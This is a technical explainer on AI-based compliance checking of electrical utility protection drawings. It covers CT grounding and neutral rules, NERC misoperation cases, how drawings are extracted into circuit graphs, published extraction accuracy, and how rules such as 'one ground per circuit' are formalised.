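# AI compliance checking of electrical utility drawings: reliability and auditability

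## What the drawings show and what a missed error can do

AI compliance checking of electrical drawings uses AI models to compare a utility's engineering drawings with written rules and report where the drawings violate them. Most of the drawings show substations, where transformers and switches connect power lines of different voltages, and in particular the low-current wiring that detects short circuits there. The rules cover requirements such as terminal numbering, circuit grounding and wire continuity. Engineers have long checked the drawings by eye, and utilities have begun to test how much of this work an AI system can take over.

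An automated checker can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a reported violation in a drawing that complies, and an engineer has to spend time checking it. A false pass is a result of "compliant" for a drawing that breaks a rule. The crew then builds from that drawing, and nobody has a reason to check it again. The error can stay in the wiring for years, because some protection circuits give normal readings with a wire missing until a short circuit occurs.

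### From single-line diagram to terminal number

Power systems carry alternating current on three conductors, the phases A, B and C. A single-line diagram (also "one-line diagram") gives an overview of the station. It shows all three phases as one line and includes only the main equipment: power lines, transformers, circuit breakers, and buses, the heavy conductors that connect several circuits. A three-line diagram shows each phase separately because a wiring error often affects only one phase.

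A schematic shows how a circuit works. The drafter arranges the symbols to make the electrical logic easy to follow, so two devices drawn side by side may stand a hundred metres apart in the yard. A wiring diagram shows the cabinet, terminal block and screw where each wire ends. Engineers reason from the schematic, and crews build from the wiring diagram. The two drawings have to agree because they describe the same circuit.

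The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, publishes short case reports called "lessons learned". In one from July 2020, *Verification of AC Quantities during Protection System Design and Commissioning*, NERC asks utilities to check both schematics and wiring diagrams, and to decide in advance whether engineering, design or testing staff are responsible for the accuracy of the wiring diagrams.

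A terminal designation is a short label, such as "X1" or "TS1-2", that identifies a single connection point and lets a person trace a connection between the schematic and the wiring diagram. The same label should appear on both drawings and on the metal strip in the cabinet. Without it, a reader may know that two devices connect but not where to attach the wire.

### Current transformers, relays and the neutral wire

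The current in a power line is too large for control-room instruments to take directly, so a current transformer (CT) around the conductor produces a smaller current in fixed proportion to it. A CT with a ratio of 1,200:5 delivers 5 amperes when the line carries 1,200. The wiring that carries this smaller current to relays and meters is called the CT secondary circuit.

A protective relay measures that signal and orders a circuit breaker to open when the readings indicate a fault. A fault is current flowing where it should not, such as from a fallen line into the earth. A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. The two cancel in sound equipment, so any difference suggests that current is escaping inside.

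The direction of current matters in such a comparison, so manufacturers mark the polarity of each CT. When current enters the primary at the mark H1, secondary current leaves at the mark X1. If someone swaps the two secondary wires, the relay receives a reversed signal, and a differential relay adds two currents that it should subtract.

The three CTs of a set normally share one return wire, the neutral. In ordinary operation the three phase currents are nearly equal in size and a third of a cycle apart, so they add up to almost nothing at every instant, and the neutral carries almost no current. When one phase has a fault to ground, the sum, called the residual current, is no longer zero, and the neutral has to carry it. In a test that NERC illustrates, a technician injects 2, 3 and 4 amperes into the three phases, a third of a cycle apart, and should measure 1.73 amperes in the return.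 Equal currents would give zero there whether or not the neutral wire was in place.

A missing neutral is therefore very hard to notice. *The Missing Link* (2021), by Taberer, Iyer and Zimmerman of the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, describes a 34.5 kV bus relay that tripped for a fault on a feeder outside its zone. The records from before the fault looked normal, so the investigators at first ruled out a wiring error. They saw the pattern only when they overlaid the records from the feeder and bus relays. The fault was on phase C, but the false difference had appeared on phases A and B. With no neutral link to return through, the secondary current from phase C had circulated through the two healthy phases.

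### Why one ground point and no more

Engineers ground the secondary circuit of a current transformer (CT) so that wiring people can touch doesn't reach a dangerous voltage. Taberer and colleagues explain that the industry guide, IEEE C57.13.3, calls for exactly one ground connection per circuit, however many windings the circuit contains.

The circuit is grounded at only one point because the earth under a substation is not all at the same voltage. During a ground fault, heavy current runs through the buried grid of conductors, and two points on that grid can differ by many volts. The voltage of a circuit with a single ground connection rises and falls with the point it touches. A second connection lets current in the earth flow in at one ground, through whatever equipment lies between, and out at the other. The relay measures this stray current along with the real signal. Taberer and colleagues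 list inaccurate measurements and damaged insulation among the results, and cite a transformer differential relay that tripped because of ground loops.

NERC's *Current Transformer Ground Relay* describes a similar mechanism in a 2013 case, although the ground there was for the steel column supporting a CT, not for a secondary circuit. Two cables grounded the column, and the utility measured the current in only one. A fault elsewhere in the station drove current up one cable and down the other, so the relay opened a breaker for a column fault that did not exist.

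The guide also specifies where the ground should go. A CT in use should be grounded at the switchboard near the relays, where a technician can disconnect the ground for testing. If the only ground were out in the yard at the CT, a ground fault could put a significant voltage on the panel where people work. An unused CT should be grounded at its own location, and the guide advises against any fuse or switch in the ground connection. A check that only counts ground symbols will therefore pass some circuits that break the rule. The checker has to determine where the ground is and whether the CT is in use.

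### Three families of rules

The rules that a drawing checker applies fall into three families.

| Family | Typical defects on the drawing | What can follow in the station |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Terminal number missing, used twice, or printed beside the wrong terminal | The crew lands a wire in the wrong place or leaves it out |
| Grounding | No ground, ground in the wrong place, or grounds at several points | Unsafe voltage on the wiring, or stray current through a relay |
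| Wiring | Open circuit, reversed polarity, short between circuits, missing phase | Wrong or absent signal at the relay; high voltage at an open CT |

One of the field cases in *The Missing Link* suggests that labelling defects should not be ranked below the others, even though they look clerical. Two sets of CTs, with ratios of 1,200:5 and 5,000:5, ended at the same relay panel, and the relay's inputs were on the wrong set. The relay read 41 amperes where the load should have produced about 167, and the transformer tripped when it was energized to pick up load. Taberer and colleagues attribute the mistake to discrepancies between the drawings and the wiring in the field.

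An open circuit endangers people directly. A CT in service still acts as a current source when the path is broken, and NERC warns that the voltage across the gap can reach 1,000 volts or more.

Taberer and colleagues mark seven common problems on a typical CT circuit: swapped phases, a second ground, cut insulation, a wrong ratio tap, reversed polarity, a missing neutral and an open circuit. Cut insulation occurs only in the yard, so no drawing check could find it. Either the drafter or the installer can introduce the other six, and a drawing check could catch them only if they are in the drawing.

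Sometimes the wiring and the drawing are both wrong. On a 161 kV line in the same collection, relays tripped incorrectly for five phase-A faults between May 2018 and July 2019. Field staff found errors in both the voltage transformer wiring and the three-line diagram. The errors may date from the replacement of one transformer a few years earlier.

### An omission that lay hidden for ten years

NERC's *Misoperation of 87N Transformer Ground Differential Relays Causing Loss of Load*, published in April 2020, describes the case most relevant to checking drawings. People made the drawings, did the wiring, ran the tests and reviewed the later work, all without AI.

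The substation fed a 13 kV distribution network through four transformers. A fifth was a spare, energised but disconnected on the low-voltage side, because with all five connected the fault current would have exceeded what the breakers could interrupt. Each transformer drew its power through a dedicated line from a much larger transformer at a 345 kV station upstream, where ten breakers formed a ring. By design, tripping a small transformer also disconnected the large one supplying it and opened breakers in the ring.

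Each of the small transformers had a neutral differential relay, device number 87N. The relay compared the current in the transformer's neutral with the residual current from the current transformers (CTs) at the 13 kV breaker. For a fault out on the network, the two currents should cancel.

Many years after the station was built, the utility had the 13 kV breakers replaced. The vendor prepared a separate wiring diagram by excerpting the overall relaying schematic and altering it to show the new breaker cabinet. Crews were supposed to read the excerpt together with the original. According to NERC, the wiring crew is believed to have relied on the excerpt alone. The excerpt lacked detailed terminal designations for the neutral-to-ground connection, and the crew connected one wire at a point that needed two. The same omission occurred on three transformers.

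The utility tested the work by injecting current through the primary equipment, which is the most demanding test available. But the testers concentrated on the circuits for the 13 kV bus and feeders because they thought the upgrade only slightly affected the transformer relaying. No problem with the relays appeared over the next ten years. Several faults occurred on the 13 kV network in that time, but none was both large enough and long enough to set off the 87N relays.

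Several years after the first retrofits, a different crew replaced the breaker on the fourth transformer. The schematics for that job contained the same problem, and this time a drawing review caught it. The crew corrected the fourth transformer, but nobody went back to check the other three. The case is now linked to NERC's advice on searching for the same problem in other equipment.

Then one phase of a 13 kV feeder faulted to ground, a routine event. The feeder's relays detected the fault and began to open the feeder breaker. Just before the breaker opened, the 87N relays on the three miswired transformers tripped at once. Three large upstream transformers also tripped, and six of the ten ring breakers opened. The feeder breaker cleared the original fault normally a moment later.

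The fourth transformer now carried the substation's whole load. Within six seconds, before operators could switch in the spare, the overload and falling voltage triggered an automatic scheme that split the 13 kV bus into four segments. Three of those had already lost their supply, so the split relieved nothing. In its final stage, the scheme tripped the fourth transformer, which opened two more ring breakers. The two ring breakers that stayed closed preserved an important transmission path and kept part of the wider area supplied.

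A drawing review thus found on one transformer an error that injection tests had missed on three. This is a single case, and the result depended on who reviewed the drawings. The United States regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), later discussed the event with NERC and its regional bodies in the *Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021). They judged that the commissioning team had not completely reviewed the engineering package before construction and so missed its chance to correct the error on paper. The utility's remedies included redrawing such circuits from templates so that fewer sheets repeat the same information. Anyone checking an excerpt like the vendor's, by eye or with software, needs to compare it with the original.

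### How often protection misoperates

The industry calls what the three relays did a "misoperation", which means that protection fails to trip when it should, trips too slowly, or trips when it should not. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest group. Failures to trip are more dangerous because equipment stays connected to a fault. ReliabilityFirst is the NERC regional body for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states. Its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) singles out, as the highest-risk example for 2024, protection that failed to trip a generator during a fault because of an error personnel had left behind.

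NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 protection system misoperations across North America in 2024, the lowest count in five years. That was equal to about 5.6% of the year's 19,370 protection system operations. Misoperations still contributed to 34 of the 60 transmission events reported that year.

Regional figures for 2025 are mixed. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports a rate of 6.0%, up from 4.6% the year before. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* reports a rate of 4.3% for the western region in the last quarter.

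Incorrect relay settings and failures of the relays themselves head the list of causes continent-wide. In its own region, ReliabilityFirst attributes 38% of misoperations to the same two causes. Another 24% fall under "AC system" and "as-left" errors, the latter being mistakes that crews leave behind after construction or maintenance, wiring errors among them. ReliabilityFirst also sorts its figures for 2020 to 2024 into broader groups:

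| Group of causes | Share of misoperations |
|---|---|
| Equipment (relays, communications, AC and DC systems) | 44% |
| Human performance (settings, logic, design and as-left errors) | 39% |
| Unknown or other | 17% |

None of these categories isolates drawing errors. ReliabilityFirst's human performance group includes mistakes in drawings, diagrams and prints, but combines them with mistakes in settings, testing and maintenance. A drawing error that misled a crew could easily be recorded as a wiring error. Settings mistakes are the most common human cause, but wiring diagrams mostly don't show settings, so even a perfect drawing checker would miss most of them. The counts also include only defects that have already caused a problem, so the three miswired relays in the NERC case went uncounted for ten years.

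### The checks between design and service

An engineering group designs a new or altered protection circuit, and someone independent of that group should then review the drawings. A crew builds the circuit, and a commissioning team tests it before and just after it goes into service. After that, real faults show whether it works. Each of these checks misses some kinds of error.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
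|---|---|---|
| Independent drawing review | Errors and contradictions on paper | Mistakes the crew makes later |
| Tests of the CT itself | Wrong ratio, wrong polarity | Errors in the wiring beyond the CT |
| Secondary current tests | Broken wires, extra grounds | Faults in how the whole circuit functions |
| Three-phase primary injection | Swapped phases, wrong ratio, reversed polarity | A missing neutral, if the currents balance |
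| Single-phase primary injection | A missing neutral | Any circuit left out of the test plan |
| Measurement under load | Wrong phase currents | Neutral defects, if the load balances |

To test for extra grounds, a technician disconnects the one intended ground and checks whether the circuit still has a path to earth. If it does, there is a second ground somewhere.

The neutral is harder to verify because measurement under load works only if the phases are unequal enough to produce a residual current. NERC notes that generators and some transformers produce hardly any. In those cases testers must create an imbalance, either by diverting one phase's current around the relay or by injecting current through one phase at a time. Single-phase injection is more thorough, but it can be expensive and keep equipment out of service longer, so NERC lets each utility decide whether it is justified. A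 utility that decides against it relies more on its drawings being correct.

A guide by IEEE working group I-25 sets out a recognised procedure for reviewing drawings. Before construction starts, the commissioning group, which had no part in the design, reviews the entire package of drawings and specifications. It checks whether the scheme will protect the equipment as intended, whether it follows the owner's design standards, and whether it contains errors that could cause a misoperation. The reviewers send serious errors back to the engineers. If the reviewers redesigned the circuit themselves, it would no longer have an independent check.

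FERC and NERC compared actual practice with that guide because FERC staff had estimated that between 18% and 36% of the misoperations on record at the start of 2019 stemmed from problems that good commissioning should have caught. Staff judged, record by record, whether the recommended tests could have detected the root cause. They counted a miswired CT, for example, but not a relay that broke down later. The range is wide because they relied on descriptions that utilities had typed into free-text fields.

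The review team then surveyed eight companies, picked partly for unusually high or low misoperation rates, and one testing contractor. The sample was small, and participation was voluntary. Only a few participants had their commissioning group review the design independently before construction, and the contractor did so only if its contract required it. Four of the eight companies allowed the same crew to install a circuit and then test it, which inclines the crew to assume that its own work is correct. Several of the participants that did check the drawings had reviewers go over the schematics and wiring diagrams with highlighters until they had marked the entire design and seen that the two matched.

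An AI drawing checker would work before construction, when correcting an error means changing a few lines on a sheet. One company told the review team that it skipped validating the design before construction because its design process already included a quality control check. A company with an automated checker could reason the same way, and a drawing that the checker wrongly passed would then reach the construction crew without a second review.

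## Reading the drawing into a circuit graph

Grounding and wiring rules concern electrical connections, which a drawing shows only as lines. A checking system therefore begins with extraction, which turns the drawing's lines, symbols and text into structured data. The result is usually a circuit graph, whose nodes are components and terminals and whose edges are the electrical connections between them. The program that applies the rules uses only this graph, so it cannot check a wire that extraction missed.

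### What each file format preserves

| Input | What the file holds | What software has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, or PDF made from a scan | Pixels | Symbols, text, lines and connections |
| PDF exported from a drafting program | Usually line coordinates and text | Symbols and connections |
| CAD (computer-aided design) file | Line coordinates, text, named symbol blocks, layers | Connections |
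| Design database | Components, terminals and connections | Nothing, if it matches the issued drawing |

A scanned PDF and an exported one look the same on screen, so a utility should find out which it has before choosing a reader. Printing a CAD file to an image discards its coordinates and its layers, which are the named groups into which a drafter sorts objects. For *CivilCADBench* (2026), a test set of civil engineering drawings, researchers plotted CAD files at 200 dots per inch into PDFs with no vector or text content, which kept the line weights and line types but lost the layers. Layer names can identify what a line stands for. In *ArchCAD-400K* (2025), a collection of architectural drawings, matching the text of the layer name "A-WALL-CONC" is enough to label a line as a concrete wall. A utility that keeps ground conductors on their own layer could identify them the same way, but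 only from the CAD file.

Even a CAD file normally records only where a line ends, not which two terminals it joins, whereas a design database stores the connection itself. *SG-ML* (2025), a language for modelling power grids, uses a substation configuration file in which each terminal is labelled with a "connectivity node", and terminals that share a node are connected. The sample file covers feeder equipment such as breakers and disconnectors. A check of CT secondary circuits would need the same record for the terminals inside the cabinets. With such a record, a program can build the graph without interpreting any lines. The crew still builds from the issued drawing, so someone has to confirm that the drawing matches the database.

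### From CAD file to graph

In *Beyond Pixels*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Vector-to-Graph, a method they tested on schematics from a regional power utility. The method first uses a software library, ezdxf, to list the file's primitives: lines, arcs, pieces of text and inserted symbol blocks. This step is fixed code, so the same file always gives the same list.

A pipeline driven by a language model groups primitives into components such as current transformers, breakers and ground symbols. It starts from inserted blocks where the drafter used them and from recognisable patterns elsewhere. It then infers the edges by combining geometric rules with the model's interpretation. Finally, it attaches text to the nodes as attributes, including terminal numbers, polarity and type of grounding. Ma and colleagues chose a model so that nobody had to write the rules by hand. As a result,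 the graph may not be deterministic, although the calculation that later runs on it is. Ma and colleagues publish no accuracy figure for the graph. A utility with a consistent block library could reduce the uncertainty by identifying standard symbols with a lookup table and leaving only the irregular ones to the model.

The geometric rule for edges connects two ends if they lie within a set tolerance of each other, because drafters don't always end a line exactly on its terminal. Suppose a wire stops 0.4 mm short of its terminal and the neighbouring terminal is 5 mm away. With a tolerance of 0.1 mm, the graph shows an open circuit that is not on the drawing. With a tolerance of 6 mm, the wire joins both terminals and merges two separate circuits. A tolerance of 1 mm gives the right answer here, but would fail on a sheet with terminals less than 1 mm apart. Running the extraction at two tolerances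 and listing the connections that change is an easy way to find the doubtful ones.

Comparing only endpoints also misses a terminal that touches the middle of a line. *PCBnet* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which extracts circuits from images of circuit-board schematics, instead measures the distance from each component pin to the wire segment.

By common convention, a dot marks a junction, and two lines that cross without a dot do not connect. In a CAD file, crossing lines usually have their ends elsewhere, so they are not read as connected, and Vector-to-Graph filters out the remaining visual crossings. In an image, the two wires form a single patch of ink. *AMSnet 2.0* (2025) cuts the patch at the intersection, orders the four loose ends by angle and rejoins the opposite pairs. *SINA* (Aldowaish, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2026) erases the crossing, redraws one wire at a time, traces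 the circuit twice and merges the results. It found 87% of the crossings in its test set and flagged no false ones. Each missed crossing would leave two separate wires joined. If a CT circuit crossed a ground conductor, for example, the graph would show a ground connection that does not exist.

Huang and colleagues match each text label to a component by starting with the nearest one and then applying three constraints. The label's prefix must suit the component type, labels in line with a component take priority, and two labels in the same area should not go to the same component. Terminal blocks are hard because their labels are in an evenly spaced row, so a shift of one position would give every terminal a plausible but wrong number.

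### Joining the sheets

Wires often continue on another sheet. The drafter ends the line at a marker naming the sheet and terminal where the wire resumes, and a matching marker on the other sheet points back. A program has to read both markers and merge them into one node. If it can't find a match for a marker, it should list that marker as unresolved.

Vector-to-Graph as published has no such step. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering diagrams from military repair manuals, registers the sheets of a multi-sheet assembly as separate entries. *CivilCADBench* at least groups pages by drawing number, which gives a program a set of sheets to search for partners.

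A program that reads each sheet separately can miss violations of the rule that a CT secondary circuit has exactly one ground. One sheet may show a ground at the relay panel and another a ground in the yard cabinet. Each sheet appears to comply on its own, so the program can detect the violation only by joining the two. Joining sheets also lets a checker compare an excerpt with its parent schematic by matching their terminal designations.

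### Simplifications that remove defects

Many circuit readers produce a netlist, a list of components and the connections they share, for use in simulation. A simulator needs a tidy circuit, but tidying can remove the faults that a compliance check is meant to find. The program by Aldowaish and colleagues keeps a piece of wiring only if it touches at least two components, and discards stubs as artefacts, although a stub may be a real open circuit. The program also merges all ground symbols into one node. This is correct for simulation, where every ground is at the same voltage, but the grounds can no longer be counted. *Sketch2Sim* (2026) describes an earlier method that assumed two connection points for every component. That assumption fails for a CT with several ratio taps, which has more than two.

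Correcting text carries a similar risk. Huang and colleagues pass doubtful labels to a language model that restricts its answers to valid naming patterns. This corrects a "1" misread as an "I", but it could also hide a drafter's mistake by correcting it.

*From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on two piping and instrumentation diagrams, the process industry's counterpart to wiring schematics. The model read each diagram ten times. When it read components and connections together, it recovered 56% of the connections on one drawing and 59% on the other. A second copy of the model worked from a list of the component tags without seeing the drawing. It recovered 50% and 38% of the connections from the list alone, and 81% and 74% when it also had a description of the process and a document of general design rules.

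So the improvement came from knowing how plants are normally built. That helps when digitising an archive of correct drawings, but on a faulty drawing the same method could add a connection that the drafter left out. Extraction for compliance work has to record what is on the page and keep any correction beside the original reading.

### Scans and the resolution problem

An older drawing may exist only as a scan, in which case software has to detect the symbols, recognise the text and trace the lines before it can build a graph. *Advanced Integration of Discrete Line Segments in Digitized P&ID* (2025) reports that its line detector sometimes read one thick line as several parallel lines. The program had to remove the duplicates before merging segments into continuous connections.

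Large drawings make this harder. *Intelligent Power Grid Design Review via Active Perception-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that power grid drawings often exceed 12,000 by 9,000 pixels, with equipment labels 2 to 3 mm high. Their system shrinks the whole drawing to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels for an overview. If the original is an A0 sheet, a 2.5 mm label shrinks from about 27 pixels high to about three, which is too small to read.

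Their system therefore uses the overview only to decide where to look. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, proposes regions such as the CT secondary circuit panel or the cluster of grounding points. The program cuts these regions from the original at full resolution, and the model reads them closely. On 12 substation drawings, the proposals matched 65% of the regions that people had marked. Those drawings measured 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, far smaller than the sheets that motivated the method. If the model doesn't propose a region, its contents never reach the later steps.

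Cutting the sheet into fixed tiles avoids that gap, but a drawing of 12,000 by 9,000 pixels needs about 108 tiles, each 1,024 pixels square. Tiles also break long, thin wires into fragments, which is why Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Circuit-MLLM* that rectangular crops suit circuits badly. A system that reads tiles therefore has to overlap them and match the wires that leave one tile with those that enter the next.

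Cropping a drawing can help a model read small marks. *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often misread the polarity of voltage and current sources in textbook diagrams, but read it reliably when given a crop of each source. The polarity marks on a CT are similarly small, but the study did not test them.

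Text recognition can also improve when a detector locates each label first. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the best engine's accuracy rose from 79% on whole drawings to 94% on located labels, and to almost 99% after correction. But the accuracy of Tesseract, the engine Tan and colleagues used in their system, fell from 78% to 49%, so a utility has to test its own combination of detector and engine. Even the best result left 3.6% of words wrong, or about seven labels on a sheet with 200. Recognition systems can also invent text. *From Drawings to Decisions* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that locates annotations on mechanical drawings and then reads them. It recovered 99.2% of the annotated information, but 11.5% of its output was hallucinated.

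### How accurate extraction is

Kumar and colleagues asked four vision-language models to list every numbered part in 494 figures from the military manuals. The models found between 61% and 87% of the parts, depending on the model and the prompt. They averaged 62% on the 26 wiring and electrical diagrams, the lowest of any figure type, compared with 79% to 84% on the two most common types. Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of item numbers in wiring layouts. In some failures, a model listed the first 10 or 15 of more than 30 parts and then stopped. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to list the item numbers before describing the parts, its score rose from 61% to 82%.

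*Enginuity* does not score connections, which proved much harder in other tests. For *Knossos and Ariadne* (2026), Guo, Zhao and colleagues generated 19,200 synthetic diagrams in six domains, so that they knew every connection, and held back 200 from each domain for testing. Huang and colleagues used more than 300 real circuit-board designs and exported an image and a netlist from each engineering file. *FlowExtract* (2026) reads maintenance flowcharts. The table gives several of the results as F1, a score that combines the share of reported items that are right with the share of real items found. Mean average precision (mAP) is a detection score that also accounts for location.

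| Test | Reader | Components | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, synthetic circuits | GPT-5.6 | 96.8% F1 (all six domains) | 77.0% F1 |
| Guo and colleagues, synthetic circuits | Claude Opus 5 | 97.4% F1 (all six domains) | 56.9% F1 |
| Huang and colleagues, circuit boards | Specialised pipeline | 94.5% mAP | 84.5% correct |
| Huang and colleagues, circuit boards | Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% mAP | 9.3% correct |
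| Zhu and colleagues, two piping diagrams | Gemini 3 Pro | 86% and 78% correct | 56% and 59% correct |
| *FlowExtract*, flowcharts | Specialised pipeline | 98.8% F1 | 54.6% found |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best connection score of the five general models that Huang and colleagues tried, at 9%. The gap between that score and GPT-5.6's 77% partly reflects the different models, but the drawings also differ greatly. The synthetic diagrams average 13 components, and the circuit boards more than 160. Density also matters within a single test. Across all six domains, GPT-5.6's connection score fell from 94% on simple diagrams to 77% on difficult ones. A crowded substation wiring diagram is probably more like the circuit boards.

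A fluent, correct description of a drawing is weak evidence that a model has read the wiring, because recognising what a circuit is for and tracing its connections are separate skills. *VLM-CAD* (2026) tested general models and a specialised reader on 122 visually noisy schematics. Gemini 3 Flash named the type of circuit correctly in 96% of cases, against 69% for the specialised reader, but all the general models scored lower than the specialised reader on connections. They often mistook crossings for junctions.

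Scores for single connections also overstate how well a program reads drawings, because a rule usually depends on a whole circuit. If errors were independent, a program that reads 84.5% of connections correctly would get every connection right in a ten-connection circuit less than one time in five. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share may be higher. Aldowaish and colleagues measured whole circuits and found that 37 of their 40 netlists matched the true topology, but they left out schematics with crossing wires because the program they were comparing with could not process them. None of these connection scores comes from substation wiring.

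### Checking the extraction before any rule runs

At these error rates, a checker needs evidence that its graph of each drawing is complete. A CAD file contains an exact list of the drawing's primitives. Every line, arc, block and piece of text should be assigned to a component, a wire, a label or the sheet's frame and notes, and the program should report any that are left over.

A scan has no list of its contents, but a program can look for what it missed by erasing everything it has recognised and showing the ink that is left. This would expose the main failure in *FlowExtract*, which traces lines back from the arrowheads it detects. When it misses an arrowhead, it loses the connection, but the untraced line would remain in the leftover ink.

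The program should also list every wire end that attaches to nothing. A loose end can come from a drafting gap wider than the tolerance, an unrecognised symbol, an unmatched sheet reference or a real open circuit. Only the last is a defect in the circuit, and the program should not delete a loose end before someone has found its cause.

The program can next compare the graph with documents outside the drawing. A terminal schedule lists each terminal in a block and the wires that connect to it, and a parts list does the same for devices. This comparison would catch the truncated lists that Kumar and colleagues saw. The program should compare names as well as totals, because one missed terminal and one invented terminal leave the total unchanged. A schedule that software generated from the same drawing may repeat the drawing's mistakes, but it can still reveal errors in reading the drawing.

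Finally, comparing two separate extractions can reveal errors. Aldowaish and colleagues have GPT-4o list the components independently of their symbol detector, and their program flags any difference in types or counts for the user. Zhu and colleagues score a graph against the correct answer by adding up missing and extra nodes, missing and extra edges, and edges of the wrong type. The same sum can measure the difference between two extractions when there is no correct answer to compare against.

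Agreement between the two routes is weak evidence unless they are independent. Chen and colleagues compare a model's solution with a circuit simulation, but the same model writes the simulation file, and they acknowledge that the simulation is reliable only if the model recognised the circuit correctly. Running one model twice has the same weakness. A better pair would be one route that reads the CAD coordinates and another that reads the plotted image.

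An invented example shows how a failed count can matter. A drawing shows one set of CTs wired through a terminal block, TB4, to a relay. TB4 has five terminals: three for the phases, one for the neutral, and one that links the neutral to ground in the yard cabinet. The relay panel has its own ground, so the circuit has two grounds and breaks the rule that allows only one. The drafter drew terminal TB4-5 as a plain circle instead of inserting the standard block, and the extraction did not recognise it.

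| Item | Expected | In the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals on TB4, from the schedule | 5 | 4 |
| Text labels, from the CAD file | 14 | 13 |
| Ground symbols, from the CAD file | 2 | 2 |
| Wire ends attached to nothing | 0 | 2 |

The ground symbols reconcile, but one of them is on a stub with no path to the CTs, so the CT circuit has exactly one ground in the graph and appears to comply. The other three rows do not reconcile, and their mismatches all trace to the same spot on the sheet, where the unattached label "TB4-5" is next to an unexplained circle and two loose wire ends. Until someone checks that spot and corrects the graph, the grounding result for this circuit should be "undetermined", meaning the evidence is too incomplete for a pass or a fail.

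## Writing a rule and computing the answer

An engineer can understand the rule "every CT secondary circuit has exactly one ground" as written, but a program cannot check it until someone defines what a circuit is, where it ends and which grounds belong to it. Two utilities could define these differently, so the same drawing could comply at one and fail at the other.

### What counts as a circuit

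Taberer and colleagues define a secondary circuit as the transformer's windings and all the equipment connected to them, such as relays, coils and contacts. A program can find this circuit on the circuit graph by starting at a CT's secondary terminals and following every edge until it finds no new nodes. The nodes it collects form a connected component, a set of nodes that are all linked, directly or indirectly, to one another and to nothing else.

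The result depends on which edges the graph contains. An auxiliary CT is a small second transformer that rescales the current. Its two windings are linked magnetically and no wire connects them, so they belong to separate circuits, each with its own ground. An edge between the windings would merge the two circuits in the graph, and the program would report two correct grounds as a violation.

Representing a relay as a single node causes the same false alarm. Taberer and colleagues show a transformer whose high-voltage and low-voltage CTs connect to separate sets of inputs on one differential relay. The graph therefore needs a node for each relay terminal, with an edge only between the two ends of the same input.

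In other differential schemes, wires connect the CT sets to each other ahead of the relay. IEEE slides on its grounding guide, C57.13.3, show a bus scheme in which CTs from three power circuits share one ground at the switchboard. Together, these CTs form one secondary circuit. A program that checked for one ground per CT set would reject this correct drawing and accept a faulty one with three grounds.

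The circuit can also extend beyond the sheet. In NERC's retrofit case, a program that read only the vendor's excerpt would have mistaken the end of the excerpt for the end of the circuit.

Some connections are inside devices or depend on the position of a switch. *Current Transformer Doble Testing Tripping Upstring Breaker* (Simard and Pong, 2024) describes a test switch that, when open, separates the relays from the CTs and shorts the CT terminals. The rule has to specify the switch position, normally the one used in service. The 2014 edition of the guide (IEEE, 2015) includes an example of extra grounds on a voltage transformer circuit that came from surge suppression inside a relay. A drawing with the relay as a plain box would not show those grounds.

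Each term in the sentence therefore calls for particular data:

| Term | What the program needs | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| "Every" | A complete list of CTs and sheets | Equipment list, drawing index |
| "CT secondary circuit" | Wires, terminals, connections inside devices, switch positions | Wiring diagrams, manufacturers' drawings |
| "Ground" | Whether a symbol means station earth, a cable shield or an equipment case | Symbol legend |
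| "Exactly one" | Whether two symbols mark the same physical point | Matching terminal designations |

The last row matters because the schematic and the wiring diagram both show the same ground. A program that joins the two drawings without matching their terminals would count it twice.

With these definitions, a person can write the rule as steps that a program can follow:

1. Take each CT on the equipment list, with its test switches in the service position.
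2. Collect every node that has a conducting path to its secondary terminals, without passing through station earth.
3. Count the physical points where this set connects to station earth.
4. Report a violation if the count is zero or more than one.
5. If the count is one, check that the ground is in the required place.

The second step excludes station earth because every properly grounded circuit connects to it. If the search continued through the earth, it would group all the CT circuits in the station as a single circuit.

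### Exceptions and editions

The 2014 edition of the IEEE guide permits a circuit without a ground where the advantages of omitting it outweigh the loss of safety. It also leaves some equipment to other standards, including gas-insulated substations, metal-clad switchgear and core-balance CTs (which enclose all three phase conductors). A program should report such circuits as outside the rule, not as compliant.

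The IEEE slides, which cover an earlier edition, give one exception in more detail. A circuit may go without a ground if its primary side is below 1,000 volts and only qualified people can reach the live parts. A drawing normally shows the voltage but not who can reach the live parts.

The required location of the ground has changed between editions. Simard and Pong report that older installations at the aluminium company Rio Tinto follow the 1983 edition, with the ground in the yard at the CT, while newer ones follow the 2014 edition, with the ground in the relay panel. In one installation they examined, three of the four secondary circuits were grounded in the yard and the other in the control room. A location check based on the 2014 edition would reject those three. The utility has to decide whether old circuits may keep their original arrangement and write that decision into the rule.

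IEEE made the 2014 edition inactive on 27 March 2025 and gives 24 July 2026 as the publication date of its replacement, C57.13.3-2025 (IEEE, 2026). The guide had no active edition for almost 16 months. Each rule should therefore include the edition it is based on, and a utility that based its rule on the 2014 text has to compare that text with the new edition.

### What a drawing can settle

Counting grounds needs only a complete set of drawings. Other rules depend on information from elsewhere:

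| Rule | What settles it |
|---|---|
| One ground per circuit; no fuse or switch in the ground connection; no missing or repeated terminal numbers | The drawings |
| Ground wire at least as large as the phase wires | The drawings and the cable schedule |
| CT ratio and phase rotation match the relay | The drawings and the relay settings |
| Ratio tap in the yard matches the drawing; insulation is sound | Inspection or testing on site |
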